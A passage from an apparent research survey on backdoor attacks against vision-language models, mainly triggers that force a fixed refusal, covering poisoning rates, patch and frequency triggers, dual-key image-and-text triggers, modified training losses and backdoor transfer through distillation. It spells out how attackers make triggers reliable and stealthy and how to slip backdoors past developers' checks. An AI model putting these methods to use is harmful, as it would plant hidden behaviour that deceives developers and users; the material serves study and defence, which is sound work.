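| Everything | 99.9% | 0.1% | 75.2 | 77.1% |
| Language model and projector, LoRA | 99.5% | 0.2% | 74.0 | 82.3% |
| Everything, LoRA | 100.0% | 0.1% | 72.4 | 21.1% |

For refusals, the choice of component hardly affects the ASR. The first row is the most surprising, because the language model in that run was frozen and had not been trained on any poisoned examples, yet it produced the attacker's exact sentence on 99.8% of triggered inputs. The encoder must have learned to turn the patch into image features that make the unchanged language model produce that sentence. A developer who checks only the language model's weights would therefore miss the backdoor.

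The choice of components to train does affect normal performance. Training everything with LoRA gave the highest ASR and the lowest VQA score. The researchers note that each method would need its own training settings for the best balance between the two, so the differences of a few points may come from the settings rather than the components.

The researchers used Grad-CAM to map which image regions most influenced the model's output. The backdoored model's map was sharply concentrated on the patch when the patch was the trigger, but more spread out when the trigger was the blended picture. The researchers infer that part of the blended pattern may be enough to activate the backdoor, which would help explain why it works at 1% when the patch does not. With both triggers, the model's attention to the main objects in the photograph was less focused than the clean model's, a change that some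 detection methods look for. The maps illustrate the researchers' explanation, but they cover only two photographs, which is too few to establish it.

### Why concept substitution is harder

In the concept substitution tests, the backdoored model had to call a car a banana and otherwise answer normally. For every kind of trigger that worked, this behavior was harder to implant than a refusal. At a 1% poisoning rate, the one-word trigger caused the substitution 73.0% of the time on LLaVA and 77.5% on Qwen, compared with 100.0% and 99.9% for refusals. When the trigger was a sentence, the substitution rates were 53.1% on LLaVA and 18.2% on Qwen.

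The model has more to learn in this case. It must detect the trigger, recognise the car, work out the normal answer and change one word in it. The correct output differs from image to image, so the gradients from poisoned examples are less consistent than they are for a fixed apology. The last column of the table above fits this explanation, since the ASR varies widely depending on which component is trained and is low when the language model is frozen.

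The attacker also has more work to do. *BackdoorVLM* selected images that clearly showed cars or bananas and used GPT-4o to write questions whose answers would name the object. It also kept unaltered examples about cars, to teach the model to keep identifying cars correctly when the trigger is absent.

Even so, the models sometimes made the substitution on clean inputs. With the small patch at 1%, LLaVA made it on 17.1% of triggered inputs and 11.2% of clean ones, so it had begun to learn the substitution without learning to recognise the patch. When the same patch was used to train refusals, LLaVA never refused, on either triggered or clean inputs. The difference may follow from the calculation for a model that can't detect the trigger. Refusals made up 1% of all the training answers, but answers about bananas probably made up a much larger share of the training examples that showed cars.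 A model that ignored the patch would therefore have had some reason to write "banana" whenever it saw a car.

### Attacks that change the training loss

An attacker who runs the training can change the loss as well as the data. Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *TrojVLM*, did this with BLIP-2, an older VLM, and trained only the adapter between its vision encoder and its language model. Their target was the normal caption or answer with a word, a sentence or a web address inserted into it. They did not test refusals. Their loss is

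L = L_LM + L_SP

The first term is the ordinary language-modelling loss, averaged separately over clean and poisoned examples so that both sets have equal weight regardless of size. The second, the semantic preservation loss, compares the embedding of each predicted token with that of the reference token and is lowest when the two embeddings point in the same direction. This loss is meant to keep the rest of the sentence faithful to the image.

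On the VQAv2 dataset, the inserted text appeared in 99.5% to 99.7% of answers about triggered images. With that text removed, the answers scored 65.4 to 66.2, close to the clean model's 66.1. Removing the extra term lowered the score for triggered images on OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that need outside knowledge, by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. The term would probably matter even less for a refusal, because a refusal contains no description of the image to preserve.

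Lyu and colleagues also tested which part of the image activates the backdoor by keeping only the 1% of image tokens that contained the trigger and setting the rest to zero. The attack success rate remained high. This is stronger evidence than an attention map because it shows that the trigger alone is enough to produce the target text.

Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, considered an attacker who has a finished model but not its training data. Their method, VLOOD, uses 3,000 clean examples from a different public dataset and a poisoned copy of each. The backdoor makes the model insert a target phrase into an otherwise normal answer. They did not test refusals.

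Their experiments show that the ordinary loss can fail when half the data are poisoned. In a captioning test, the model inserted the phrase for 99.9% of triggered images, but also for 62.7% of clean ones. When half of the training answers contain the phrase, training strongly favours inserting it if the model cannot tell whether the trigger is present. At a poisoning rate of 1%, training would favour a normal answer in the same situation.

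VLOOD deals with this by changing the loss to

L = (1 − λ)(L_clean + L_CKP) + λ(L_poisoned + L_CCP)

L_clean and L_poisoned are the ordinary losses on the two sets. L_CKP measures how far the new model's output probabilities on clean inputs have moved from those of the original model. L_CCP keeps the predicted embeddings on poisoned inputs close to those of the reference answer. The weight λ changes during training to emphasize whichever set the model performs worse on.

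Lyu and colleagues added these parts one at a time. L_CKP alone eliminated the false triggers, but it also eliminated the backdoor, reducing the ASR to 0.0%. L_CCP alone increased false triggers to 85.2% of clean images. Adjusting λ alone removed the false triggers and kept the ASR at 99.9%, but made the captions worse. The full loss gave the same ASR and FTR with better captions. The changing weight was therefore mainly responsible for separating triggered from clean inputs, while the other terms helped to preserve quality. On VQAv2, the full method had an ASR of 98.3% and an FTR of 0.7%, and the VQA score fell from 66.1 to 60.9.

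*BackdoorVLM* tests a modified loss with a refusal as the target. The attack, called BadToken, reweights clean and poisoned examples and keeps the image features close to those of a clean model. It made LLaVA refuse on 99.9% of triggered inputs, with a VQA score of 65.6. When the researchers trained the same components with LoRA and the ordinary loss, the model refused on 100.0% of triggered inputs and scored 72.4. The modified loss therefore did not increase refusals and lowered the VQA score by almost seven points, although the researchers used BadToken's original weights without adjusting them for this setting. The ordinary loss already works so well for a fixed refusal that a modified loss can improve little.

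### Newer triggers and targets

Later work has focused on making the trigger or the output less conspicuous. In *FreqDoor*, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026) spread the trigger over the image's frequencies. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Their trigger mixes some amplitudes from another image into the photograph but leaves the phases alone, because the phases carry most of the visible structure. They trained the model to insert a fixed segment of text into an otherwise normal answer, and did not test refusals.

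With 40% of the training data poisoned, the ASR on VQAv2 was 99.6% for BLIP-2, 92.4% for InstructBLIP and 79.6% for a LLaVA model. These results are compatible with the failure of the sinusoidal signal in *BackdoorVLM*, where the poisoning rate was 1%. The trigger depended on changes that are relatively easy to measure. When Prodhan and colleagues confined it to low frequencies, which represent gradual changes across the image, it worked on 50% to 56% of images in a captioning test. When they confined it to middle or high frequencies, it altered the image less but worked on at most 4% of images.

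Prodhan and colleagues trained only the projector, partly because they expected the trigger's signal to fade among the billions of weights in a language model. In *BackdoorVLM*, training only the language model with a patch trigger produced refusals on 99.6% of triggered inputs, which gives little support to that concern. But training the projector takes less compute, which may be reason enough for an attacker to choose it.

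*Phantasia* changes the target instead. When its noise trigger is present, the model answers a question that the attacker chose in advance, q*, in place of the user's question q:

f(T(I, q)) = f(I, q*)

In the VQA tests, the hidden question was which colours were most prominent. If a user asks how many slices of pizza are on the table, the model might reply "red and white", which is true of the photograph but doesn't answer the question. To implant this behaviour, the attacker first trains a teacher model to answer the hidden question on triggered images. The attacker then trains the student model that will be distributed to give the same answers when the user asks something else. Two extra loss terms bring the student's attention and token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

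The reported ASR for BLIP, a smaller VLM, was 55.2% on VQAv2 and 73.1% on OK-VQA. These figures measure how similar the output is to the expected answer, so they are not comparable with the rates for attacks that target a fixed sentence. The elaborate training barely improved on older methods on VQAv2, where the best of the four adapted to the same target reached 54.6%.

*Phantasia* treats refusal as something the attacker should avoid. If the hidden question is too specific, such as which sport the people are playing, the model will decline to answer for most images, and the repeated refusals make the attack easy to detect. Fixed phrases are also easy to detect. A filter that removes out-of-place words from the output cut the attack success rate of TrojVLM from 98.2% to 1.8% and that of VLOOD from 93.2% to 2.9%. The filter would probably be less useful against a refusal backdoor, because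 when the whole answer is an apology, none of its words look out of place. A defender would do better to check whether the output stays the same when the image changes.

In all these attacks, the attacker has to choose the target before training. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction for image captions in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*. They poisoned the data by pasting many different small pictures into larger images and pairing each resulting image with a caption of the small picture. The model learned a general rule, to describe the inserted picture and ignore the rest, so the attacker could later obtain new captions by making new triggers. They did not test VQA or refusals. Their method starts from a picture that matches the desired caption, and it is not obvious which picture would match "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that."

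## Triggers that need both the image and the question

An attacker can split a trigger into two parts, so that the backdoor activates only when a certain pattern is in the image and a certain word is in the question. Walmer and colleagues introduced this design in December 2021, in the first study of backdoors in VQA models, and called it a dual-key backdoor.

In their main example, the image part is a small square patch at the centre of the photograph, and the text part is the word "consider" at the start of the question. If A adds the patch to an image and B adds the word to a question, the backdoored model f should satisfy four conditions:

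f(I, q) = the normal answer

f(A(I), q) = the normal answer

f(I, B(q)) = the normal answer

f(A(I), B(q)) = "wallet"

The two middle conditions are new. They are meant to make users less likely to discover the backdoor by accident, because few will happen to supply both parts at once.

A backdoor that outputs a refusal instead of "wallet" would have the same four conditions and training method, though the success rates may differ. Current VLMs don't have the object detector that caused much of the difficulty in this study, but they often have a frozen vision encoder, which can cause a similar problem.

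### Getting the patch past the object detector

The attacker in this study can't change the object detector, which the user gets from a trusted source. A plain coloured patch can fail as a trigger if none of the 36 regions that the detector describes corresponds to it, or if the detector describes it differently from one image to the next. In some images, the detector labelled a blue patch as a blue sign and a magenta one as a lit screen.

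The remedy was to compute a patch that makes the detector report a chosen object with a chosen attribute, such as purple flowers. Let p be the patch, and let Pᵢ be the probabilities that the detector assigns to labels for region i after p has been pasted onto an image. The researchers looked for the patch that minimises

L(p) = Σᵢ −log Pᵢ(flowers) + λ Σᵢ −log Pᵢ(purple)

over many training images. Only the pixels of the patch change during this search, and the detector's weights stay fixed. The weight λ is small because the attribute is easier to obtain than the object. The researchers think this is because attributes depend mostly on colour and texture, and objects on larger structures. The resulting patch often produces several regions with the chosen label.

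The purple flowers give the VQA model a clear and consistent signal, which it learns from the poisoned examples to connect with the unrelated answer "wallet". The patch is computed in a similar way to an adversarial perturbation, but it targets the detector and would not produce "wallet" in a model without the backdoor.

Using a picture of real purple flowers as the patch gave an attack success rate of 70.7%, compared with 98.3% for the computed patch. The choice of object therefore matters less than how strongly and consistently the detector responds to the patch.

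### Why most of the altered examples keep their correct answers

Walmer and colleagues divided the poisoned data into three equal groups:

| Patch in the image | "Consider" in the question | Answer in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Wallet" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer |
| No | Yes | Correct answer |

Negative examples contain only one part of the trigger and keep their original answer. The VQAv2 training set has about 444,000 questions, so poisoning 1% of them alters about 4,400 examples, of which only about 1,500 have the answer "wallet".

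Without the negative examples, the patch and the word would always occur together in the training data. A model could then achieve the same loss by detecting only the word, which is easier than detecting both. Walmer and colleagues confirmed this by training models without negative examples. The ASR was almost 100%, but the word alone also activated the backdoor on 98.2% of questions in models trained with the computed patch and 100.0% in those trained with a magenta one.

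With negative examples, only half of the training questions that begin with "consider" have the answer "wallet". A model that ignores the patch can at best give "wallet" a probability of one half on these questions, which adds an average of log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss per question. A model that detects the patch can avoid nearly all of this extra loss. The negative examples with only the patch similarly penalize a model that ignores "consider", but they seem to matter less, because the patch alone almost never activated the backdoor even without them.

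### Results for the fixed answer "wallet"

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the best computed patch had an ASR of 98.3%, and the word alone activated the backdoor on 1.1% of questions. The other four computed patches had ASRs of 89% to 91%. Plain patches had lower ASRs, 80.1% for the best colour and 74.4% on average over five colours, and with them the word alone activated the backdoor on 29.1% of questions. Each figure is an average over eight models trained from different random starting points. Clean accuracy was 60.7% with the best computed patch and 60.8% without a backdoor.

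The next table compares the best computed patch with the magenta patch, which the researchers chose as the best plain patch because the word alone activated the backdoor least often with it.

| Patch | Poisoning rate | ASR with both parts | Activation by the word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magenta | 0.1% | 66.7% | 45.1% |
| Magenta | 1% | 78.5% | 22.7% |
| Magenta | 10% | 87.1% | 14.1% |
| Computed | 0.1% | 91.1% | 1.3% |
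| Computed | 1% | 98.3% | 1.1% |
| Computed | 10% | 98.8% | 0.9% |

At 0.1% poisoning, the magenta patch and the trigger word together achieve a moderate ASR, but the word alone achieves two thirds of that rate, so the model has learned rather little about the patch. More poisoned data helps, but even at 10% the magenta patch does not match the computed patch at 0.1%, where only about 150 training examples have the answer "wallet". The clarity of the image signal mattered more here than the amount of poisoned data.

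### The TrojVQA collection

Walmer and colleagues also released TrojVQA, a collection of 840 VQA models for research on defences. It contains 240 models with dual-key backdoors, 360 with one-part triggers and 240 clean models. The models combine ten VQA architectures with four detectors, and the triggers and target answers vary. With this many labelled models, researchers can measure how well a defence separates backdoored models from clean ones. A defence might analyse the models' weights or use trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that would activate a suspected backdoor.

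In models with one-part triggers, a trigger word had an average ASR of 100.0%, a computed patch 89.0% and a plain patch 58.6%, which shows how much the signals differ in clarity. Results from the two-part models suggest that better VQA models learn the image part more fully. With the simplest detector and computed patches, the smallest architecture and the most accurate one both had ASRs of about 88%, but the word alone activated the backdoor on 12.2% of questions in the smallest and 7.2% in the most accurate. More capable detectors made the attack more successful, except for the most advanced of the four. Walmer and colleagues did not establish which of that detector's design changes was responsible.

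### Two-part triggers in current models

*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* applied the idea to models that generate text. For VQA, the researchers combined a red patch with the word "perhaps", and the target answer was "nothing", which is again not a refusal. They used negative examples of both kinds. When 1% of the training data had the full trigger, a model based on LLaMA-7B had an ASR of 89.0%, and the word alone activated the backdoor in 21.9% of cases. At 5%, the figures were 95.7% and 6.0%. The patch alone almost never activated it. The 1% and 5% rates leave out the negative examples, so the attacker altered about three times as much data.

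In a text-only experiment from the same study, halving the number of negative examples raised the activation rate for one incomplete trigger from 3.4% to 35.1%. Adding more can lower such rates but may also make the full trigger slightly less reliable.

*BackdoorVLM* tested two-part triggers with a refusal as the target answer. Its main experiment included no negative examples containing only one part of the trigger. Across three attacks and two models, the text part caused refusals on 99.8% to 100.0% of inputs, with or without the image part, while the image part alone caused refusals on 0.0%. These attacks are in effect text backdoors with an unnecessary image patch. The researchers tried training for up to five epochs on only one attack, and the image part still did not matter.

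The result matches what Walmer and colleagues found when they left out the negative examples. The training data never penalised a model for relying on the text alone, so the experiment shows which signal a VLM uses when either would be enough, but leaves open whether it can learn to require both.

*BackdoorVLM* did not test the Dual-Key attack itself with refusals. Its version computes a patch that resembles the target, such as a banana, and a refusal has no obvious visual counterpart. In the original attack, the patch did not have to match the answer. It represented purple flowers, and the answer was "wallet". An attacker could pair this kind of patch with a refusal, but how well that would work in a current VLM is untested.

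### Adding negative examples for refusals

In a supplementary experiment, *BackdoorVLM* added two negative examples for each poisoned example, one with only the text part of the trigger and the other with only the image part. With 200 refusals in the training data, 600 of the 20,600 examples (2.9%) are altered.

A measure from Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, helps to interpret the results. They studied backdoors in a model that edits pictures according to written instructions, and asked how much of the effect requires both parts of the trigger. If v is the strength of the effect under each condition, then

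joint effect = v(both) − v(text alone) − v(image alone) + v(neither)

Wang and colleagues based v on the similarity between pictures, but the formula also works with refusal rates. The joint effect is 100 points for a perfect two-part trigger and zero for a pure text trigger. The last column below applies the formula to the refusal results, assuming that clean inputs produce no forced refusals. The image part alone never produced a refusal rate above 0.1%.

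| Model | Trigger | Text alone | Both parts | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Word and noise patch | 79.1% | 81.7% | 2.6 |
| LLaVA | Short string and computed patch | 9.3% | 98.8% | 89.5 |
| LLaVA | Symbols around words and blended pattern | 80.0% | 92.8% | 12.8 |
| Qwen | Word and noise patch | 9.8% | 93.6% | 83.8 |
| Qwen | Short string and computed patch | 5.8% | 98.4% | 92.6 |
| Qwen | Symbols around words and blended pattern | 7.3% | 100.0% | 92.6 |

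In four of the six rows, the text part alone activates the backdoor less than 10% of the time, while both parts together activate it at least 93% of the time. The models in those rows have largely learned to require both parts, so a refusal backdoor with a two-part trigger can work in a current VLM. *BackdoorVLM* presents these results as evidence that text still overwhelms the image, and the text part alone does activate the backdoor more often than the image part alone in every row.

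The noise patch failed on LLaVA probably because the model could not detect it. The same kind of patch had failed as a one-part trigger at a poisoning rate of 1%. As explained above, a model that detects only the word should give the refusal a probability of about one half. The other half is spread across many wordings of normal answers, so the fixed apology will often be the most probable single output. This would explain why the model refused about 80% of the time whether or not the patch was present.

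The computed patch did much better than the noise patch on LLaVA, as it had in the older models. The computation may not be the only reason, because the computed patch always appeared in the same corner, while the noise patch's position varied. Walmer and colleagues found that varying the position of a magenta patch lowered its ASR from 78.5% to 71.4% and raised the rate at which the word alone activated the backdoor from 22.7% to 36.8%. A computed patch worked about equally well whether its position was fixed or varied.

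Qwen's result with the noise patch is more surprising. As a one-part trigger at 1%, this kind of patch caused refusals on only 5.2% of inputs, yet Qwen learned to use it as one of two conditions. The negative examples may have helped by making the patch much more informative. Refusals are rare across all training examples, but they make up half of those with the trigger word, and only the patch distinguishes them from the other half.

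Negative examples can also fail entirely. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) used them to train robot-control models with a trigger that combined the robot's joint positions with an image pattern. An incomplete trigger never activated the backdoor on one dataset, but activated it 46% of the time on another, slightly more often than the complete trigger did.

### Why the text part dominates

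Walmer and colleagues attribute the dominance of text to its clearer signal, and their one-part models support this explanation. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* similarly conjectures that a meaningful word has stronger features for a language model than a meaningless red square.

The same imbalance can arise without an image. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a text-only trigger that requires both a special word and an input above a certain length. Even with training examples for all four combinations, the model tended to respond to the word more than the length, so the researchers added examples close to the length threshold. Text may therefore dominate in VLMs mainly because it is the clearer signal, rather than because the other signal is an image.

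In Wang and colleagues' picture-editing model, the text part of the trigger accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's effect in all 18 configurations tested, and the joint effect was slightly negative. The image triggers did work when trained alone, with ASRs of 61% to 78%, against 99.6% for the text triggers. Text dominated even when some poisoned examples paired only the image part with the attacker's output, which directly rewarded learning the image part. Wang and colleagues suggest that text produces stronger and more consistent gradients, so learning the word reduces the loss fastest, and learning the image part then reduces it little further. They also suggest that training may discard fine image details that are hard to align with text. They did not test either explanation separately.

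Models without backdoors also favour text in one respect. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, compared the attention that an average text token and an average image token receive while the model writes its answer:

index = (attention to text / number of text tokens) / (attention to image / number of image tokens)

In the last two layers, the index was 15.6 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 33.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the models that *BackdoorVLM* used. An image produces many tokens with overlapping content, and Wu and colleagues argue that this spreads attention thinly across them. In Qwen, the image tokens together still received 54.4% of the attention. A small patch directly affects only a few of those tokens, so it may be at a disadvantage to a trigger word.

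This is weaker evidence than the training experiments, because the amount of attention a token receives doesn't show how much it influences the answer. Wu and colleagues call the index diagnostic, not causal. In their tests on LLaVA, the image mattered most for the questions with the highest index, where removing it lowered accuracy from 30% to 10%.

*FlowHijack* (2026), a study of backdoors in robot-control models, reports that these models often depend more on vision than on text and respond only weakly to small changes in the text.

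### Are two-part triggers stealthier?

Walmer and colleagues argue that spreading the trigger across image and text makes accidental discovery exponentially less likely. Suppose that, by chance, one question in 1,000 contains the trigger word and one image in 10,000 contains something like the patch. If these events are independent, both occur in one input out of 10 million. A backdoor that needed only the word would activate by accident once in 1,000 inputs, so requiring the patch as well would seem to make accidents 10,000 times rarer.

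The benefit is much smaller if the word alone sometimes activates the backdoor. With the best computed patch, the word alone does so on 1.1% of questions, which means one accidental activation in about 91,000 inputs, about 90 times rarer than with the word as the only trigger. With plain patches, the rate is 29.1%, which would mean one accident in about 3,400 inputs. With the refusal backdoors that *BackdoorVLM* trained without negative examples, there would be one in 1,000, so the second part of the trigger would bring no benefit. *BackdoorVLM* also describes two-part triggers as often stealthier because they exploit the connections between image and text inside the model, but its main refusal results don't support this explanation.

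A two-part trigger is also at least as easy to see as a patch alone, because anyone who looks at the photograph can still find the patch, and the question contains an extra word. The negative examples, which make up two thirds of the altered training examples, have correct answers, so a reviewer who checks only the answers would not notice them. However, they triple the number of images and questions that someone could recognise as altered.

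Any added secrecy comes with less control over when the backdoor activates, because the attacker has to influence both the image and the question. The seller who puts a trigger on photographs of his goods does not normally write the inspector's questions. *FlowHijack* points out that an attacker can't easily insert words into someone else's instructions without being noticed. The design suits an attacker who submits both inputs, or one who can expect a certain word in the questions because an application always uses the same wording. In the second case, the word doesn't help prevent accidental activation, because it appears in every question.

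Refusal backdoors probably also benefit less from this protection than backdoors that give a fixed wrong answer. An occasional accidental refusal is less likely to expose the backdoor than an answer such as "wallet", so an attacker may prefer a one-part trigger, which is easier to implant and use.

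## Backdoors inherited from a teacher model, a language model or model code

A VLM can have a refusal backdoor even if its developer finds no refusals in the training data. The backdoor can come from another model that the VLM is trained to imitate, someone else's language model that it is built around, or downloaded code used to run it.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In offline distillation, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student trains on those answers. If the teacher has a refusal backdoor and some of the prompts contain the trigger, the teacher refuses to answer them, and its refusals affect the student in the same way as poisoned triples. A developer could find these refusals by reading the teacher's answers.

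In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers. At each point in an answer, the teacher supplies only its probabilities for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The developer needs images and questions but no reference answers.

This method seems safer because a student that starts without a backdoor answers normally even when the trigger is present, so the texts it trains on contain no refusals at first. Fu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor still passes from teacher to student.

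Let c be the context in which a model chooses its next token, which consists of the image, the text input and the part of the answer that the student has already written. Let π_S(v | c) and π_T(v | c) be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v in that context. Training minimises the average, over the contexts that arise in the student's own answers, of

D(c) = Σ over tokens v of π_S(v | c) · log [π_S(v | c) / π_T(v | c)]

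This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions. It is zero when they agree on every token and grows as they differ more. Researchers call this version the reverse KL because it weights the terms of the sum by the student's probabilities, whereas the forward KL uses the teacher's.

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, not just the token the student generated. Suppose the student describes a triggered image as "Two dogs run across a field." At the first position, a backdoored teacher gives "Two" a very low probability and "Sorry" a high one. Training on this position makes the student slightly more likely to output "Sorry", even though its caption contains no apology and the teacher has generated no text.

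### A sharp threshold

Fu and colleagues gave each teacher a refusal backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data. The students started as official models without a backdoor. The researchers then added triggered images to the students' prompts, so the poisoning rate here is the share of prompts that contain the trigger. Distillation changed only the students' language models, so a student had to learn to recognise the trigger from image features that its unmodified vision encoder produced.

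The table shows results on Flickr8k, a captioning dataset, for six teacher-student pairs from three model families. The researchers tested the InternVL2.5 students after 100 training steps and the others after 400.

| Teacher → student | Highest rate with an ASR of 0% | ASR at the next rate | ASR one rate higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B → 7B | 5% | 3.9% (at 7.5%) | 99.1% (at 10%) |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B → 7B | 10% | 99.4% (at 12.5%) | 99.8% (at 15%) |
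| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B → 7B | 5% | 66.5% (at 7.5%) | 99.7% (at 10%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B → 3B | 7.5% | 72.8% (at 10%) | 98.6% (at 12.5%) |
| InternVL2.5, 8B → 8B | 0% | 34.7% (at 2.5%) | 97.5% (at 5%) |
| InternVL2.5, 8B → 2B | 2.5% | 72.0% (at 5%) | 85.0% (at 7.5%) |

The smaller Qwen student, for example, never refused at poisoning rates up to 7.5%. It refused on 72.8% of triggered images at a 10% poisoning rate and on 98.6% at 12.5%. Its FTR was at most 0.4%, and no pair in the table had an average FTR above 2%. Captions of clean images stayed about as good as before.

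Each figure is an average over three runs, which can hide an all-or-nothing result. The 66.5% for the larger Qwen student has a standard deviation of 57.6 points, which is only possible if two runs reached almost 100% and the third stayed at about zero.

The smaller Qwen student showed the same pattern in VQA. On VQAv2, the ASR was low at small poisoning rates, then rose steeply and levelled off near its maximum. On TextVQA, it rose only at a higher poisoning rate. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to characteristics of the tasks but don't say which ones.

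The threshold poisoning rate also generally fell when the student trained for longer, so a rate of 7.5% is not safe in itself. In a separate set of runs at a rate of 10%, the smaller Qwen student had an ASR of 0.0% after 350 steps, 74.0% after 400 and 98.1% after 800. Researchers who had stopped at step 350 would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor doesn't spread.

In offline distillation, the ASR increased gradually with the poisoning rate and training time, with no such sharp threshold. This was true of two offline methods, tested with the same teacher, prompts and amount of training as on-policy distillation. In one, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's answers, and in the other it matched the teacher's probabilities on those answers using the forward KL.

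Comparing the two models on every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of compute, so developers often compare them on only a few. The choice of tokens affects the backdoor, but comparing fewer does not reliably protect against it. When the comparison used the teacher's ten most probable tokens, a poisoning rate of 2.5% was enough for an ASR of 100%, but the student also refused on 100% of clean images, which any developer would notice. When it used the student's own ten most probable tokens, an average ASR of 90% or more required a poisoning rate of 12.5%, and the FTR was 0.9%.

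### Why the backdoor appears so suddenly

To explain the threshold, Fu and colleagues divide the vocabulary into refusal tokens, such as "Sorry", and all other tokens. Let p be the total probability that the student gives to refusal tokens in some context, and p_T the total that the teacher gives to them. The divergence then separates into

D = p log(p / p_T) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p) / (1 − p_T)] + p·C_R + (1 − p)·C_N

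The first two terms compare how likely the models are to refuse. C_R measures how much the models differ in their choice among refusal tokens, and C_N measures the same for the other tokens. The derivation treats C_R and C_N as fixed.

It is easier to follow the student's progress on the scale of log-odds,

z = log[p / (1 − p)]

which is zero when p is one half and strongly negative when p is small. The derivative of D with respect to p is z − h, where

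h = log[p_T / (1 − p_T)] + C_N − C_R

is the teacher's tendency to refuse on the same scale. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Training therefore pushes z upwards with a strength of

p(1 − p)(h − z)

The factor h − z is the distance between the student and the teacher, so a student further away should move faster. But the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the student almost never refuses, which slows it down.

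Suppose two students start with refusal probabilities of 1% and 0.01% on a triggered image. The teacher refuses with a probability of 99% and C_R equals C_N, so h = 4.6.

| Quantity | Student starting at 1% | Student starting at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| z | −4.6 | −9.2 |
| h − z | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| Push on z | 0.091 | 0.0014 |

The second student is further from the teacher, yet the push on it is about 66 times weaker. Fu and colleagues also estimate how much training a student needs before the backdoor takes hold. The amount is roughly proportional to

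1 / [p(h − z)]

with p and z at their starting values. This gives 10.9 for the first student and 724 for the second, or about 67 times as much.

Each increase in p makes the next push stronger, so a student can train for hundreds of steps with no visible change and then begin to refuse within a few dozen more. This last stage also speeds up once the student sometimes writes "I'm sorry, but" itself, because its training texts then include refusals it has begun, and it learns from the teacher's probabilities how to continue them.

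Only triggered images push z upward, so at a low poisoning rate training can end before the student gets past the slow stage. The forward KL has no such stage. With the same simplifications, its push on z is p_T − p, which is 0.98 for the first student in the example and 0.99 for the second. This fits the gradual increase under offline distillation.

The theory also predicts that the student can learn to refuse without writing refusals. To test this, the researchers trained one group of students on answers they had written at the start, while another group wrote new answers throughout training. After 400 steps, the ASR was 0.4% with fixed answers and 74.0% with new ones. After 800 steps, it was 98.9% and 98.1%. Writing new answers made the backdoor appear earlier, but the teacher's probabilities on the fixed answers were enough to produce it.

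The theory considers each context separately, but the results suggest that the effect of training on triggered images also depends on the rest of the training data. Longer training may therefore not always make up for a lower poisoning rate. At a rate of 10%, the LLaVA student with the 13B teacher had not refused once after 400 steps, or about 640 triggered prompts. In another set of runs, at 15%, it refused on about 90% of triggered images after only about 480 such prompts. The clean prompts may explain the difference, because they push the same weights away from refusing and make up a larger share of the training at 10% than at 15%.

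### Removing the refusals does not help much

A cautious developer might delete every refusal that the student writes during training. Fu and colleagues did this before calculating the loss, so the student never trained on a refusal. After 400 steps, the six students still had ASRs between 78.1% and 99.7%, with FTRs of at most 1.5%. The poisoning rate was 15% for the LLaVA student with the larger teacher and 10% for the others.

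The same filter substantially reduced the ASR in both offline methods, which depend much more on the teacher's written refusals than on-policy distillation does. In on-policy distillation, a harmless caption is enough to transfer the backdoor because the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to words that don't appear in the caption, as in the example of the two dogs.

On triggered images, the students' probability of opening with a refusal token rose before the attack success rate (ASR) did, but on clean images it stayed low. A developer monitoring this probability would therefore need triggered images to see anything unusual, and if they knew which images were triggered, they could remove them.

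### A teacher that needs no triggers in the student's data

In the attacks so far, the attacker must control the teacher and also get triggered images into the developer's prompts, often one in ten or more. These images have no suspicious answers attached, but they are still a lot of data to plant in someone else's training set. Fu and colleagues also considered an attacker who controls only the teacher, while the developer distils it on public data without triggers.

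For this attack, the researchers trained a teacher that still answers questions about triggered images normally but gives refusal tokens a higher probability. The trigger was a faint texture over the whole image. Ordinary photographs also contain fine texture, so the researchers expected some of them to raise the teacher's refusal probability slightly, and they expected the student to learn this tendency from clean images.

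The attack worked, but less well. With the smaller Qwen student on Flickr8k, the ASR was 73.0% and the FTR was 5.0%. Stronger versions of the attack had ASRs of up to 88.1%, but the student then also refused on 15.8% of clean images. Even at an FTR of 5.0%, the student refused to describe one ordinary photograph in 20, which a developer could well notice. The FTR varied widely between runs (standard deviation 5.1 points), so the backdoor was probably much harder to notice in some students than in others.

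Fu and colleagues say that the mechanism behind this attack remains unclear. A student that copied the teacher exactly would mostly answer questions about triggered images normally, because the teacher does. The explanation they offer assumes that the teacher's tendency to refuse increases steadily with the strength of the texture.

In all these experiments, the student and teacher came from the same model family. Whether a backdoor would pass from, say, a Qwen teacher to a LLaVA student is still unknown.

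### A backdoor learned from text alone

If a language model already refuses whenever a certain word appears, a vision-language model built around it might do the same, even if nobody has poisoned any images.

The closest evidence comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*. They fine-tuned finished VLMs on text alone, leaving the vision encoder unchanged, rather than building a VLM from a backdoored language model. Their results therefore show whether a backdoor learned without images still works when an image is present, but not whether it would survive the training that connects a language model to a vision encoder.

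The researchers combined 14 models with four kinds of text trigger to make 56 refusal backdoors. The target answer was a fixed apology stating that the model is an AI agent and cannot answer. In tests without an image, the models refused 96.5% to 100% of prompts with the trigger and 0% to 27% of prompts without it.

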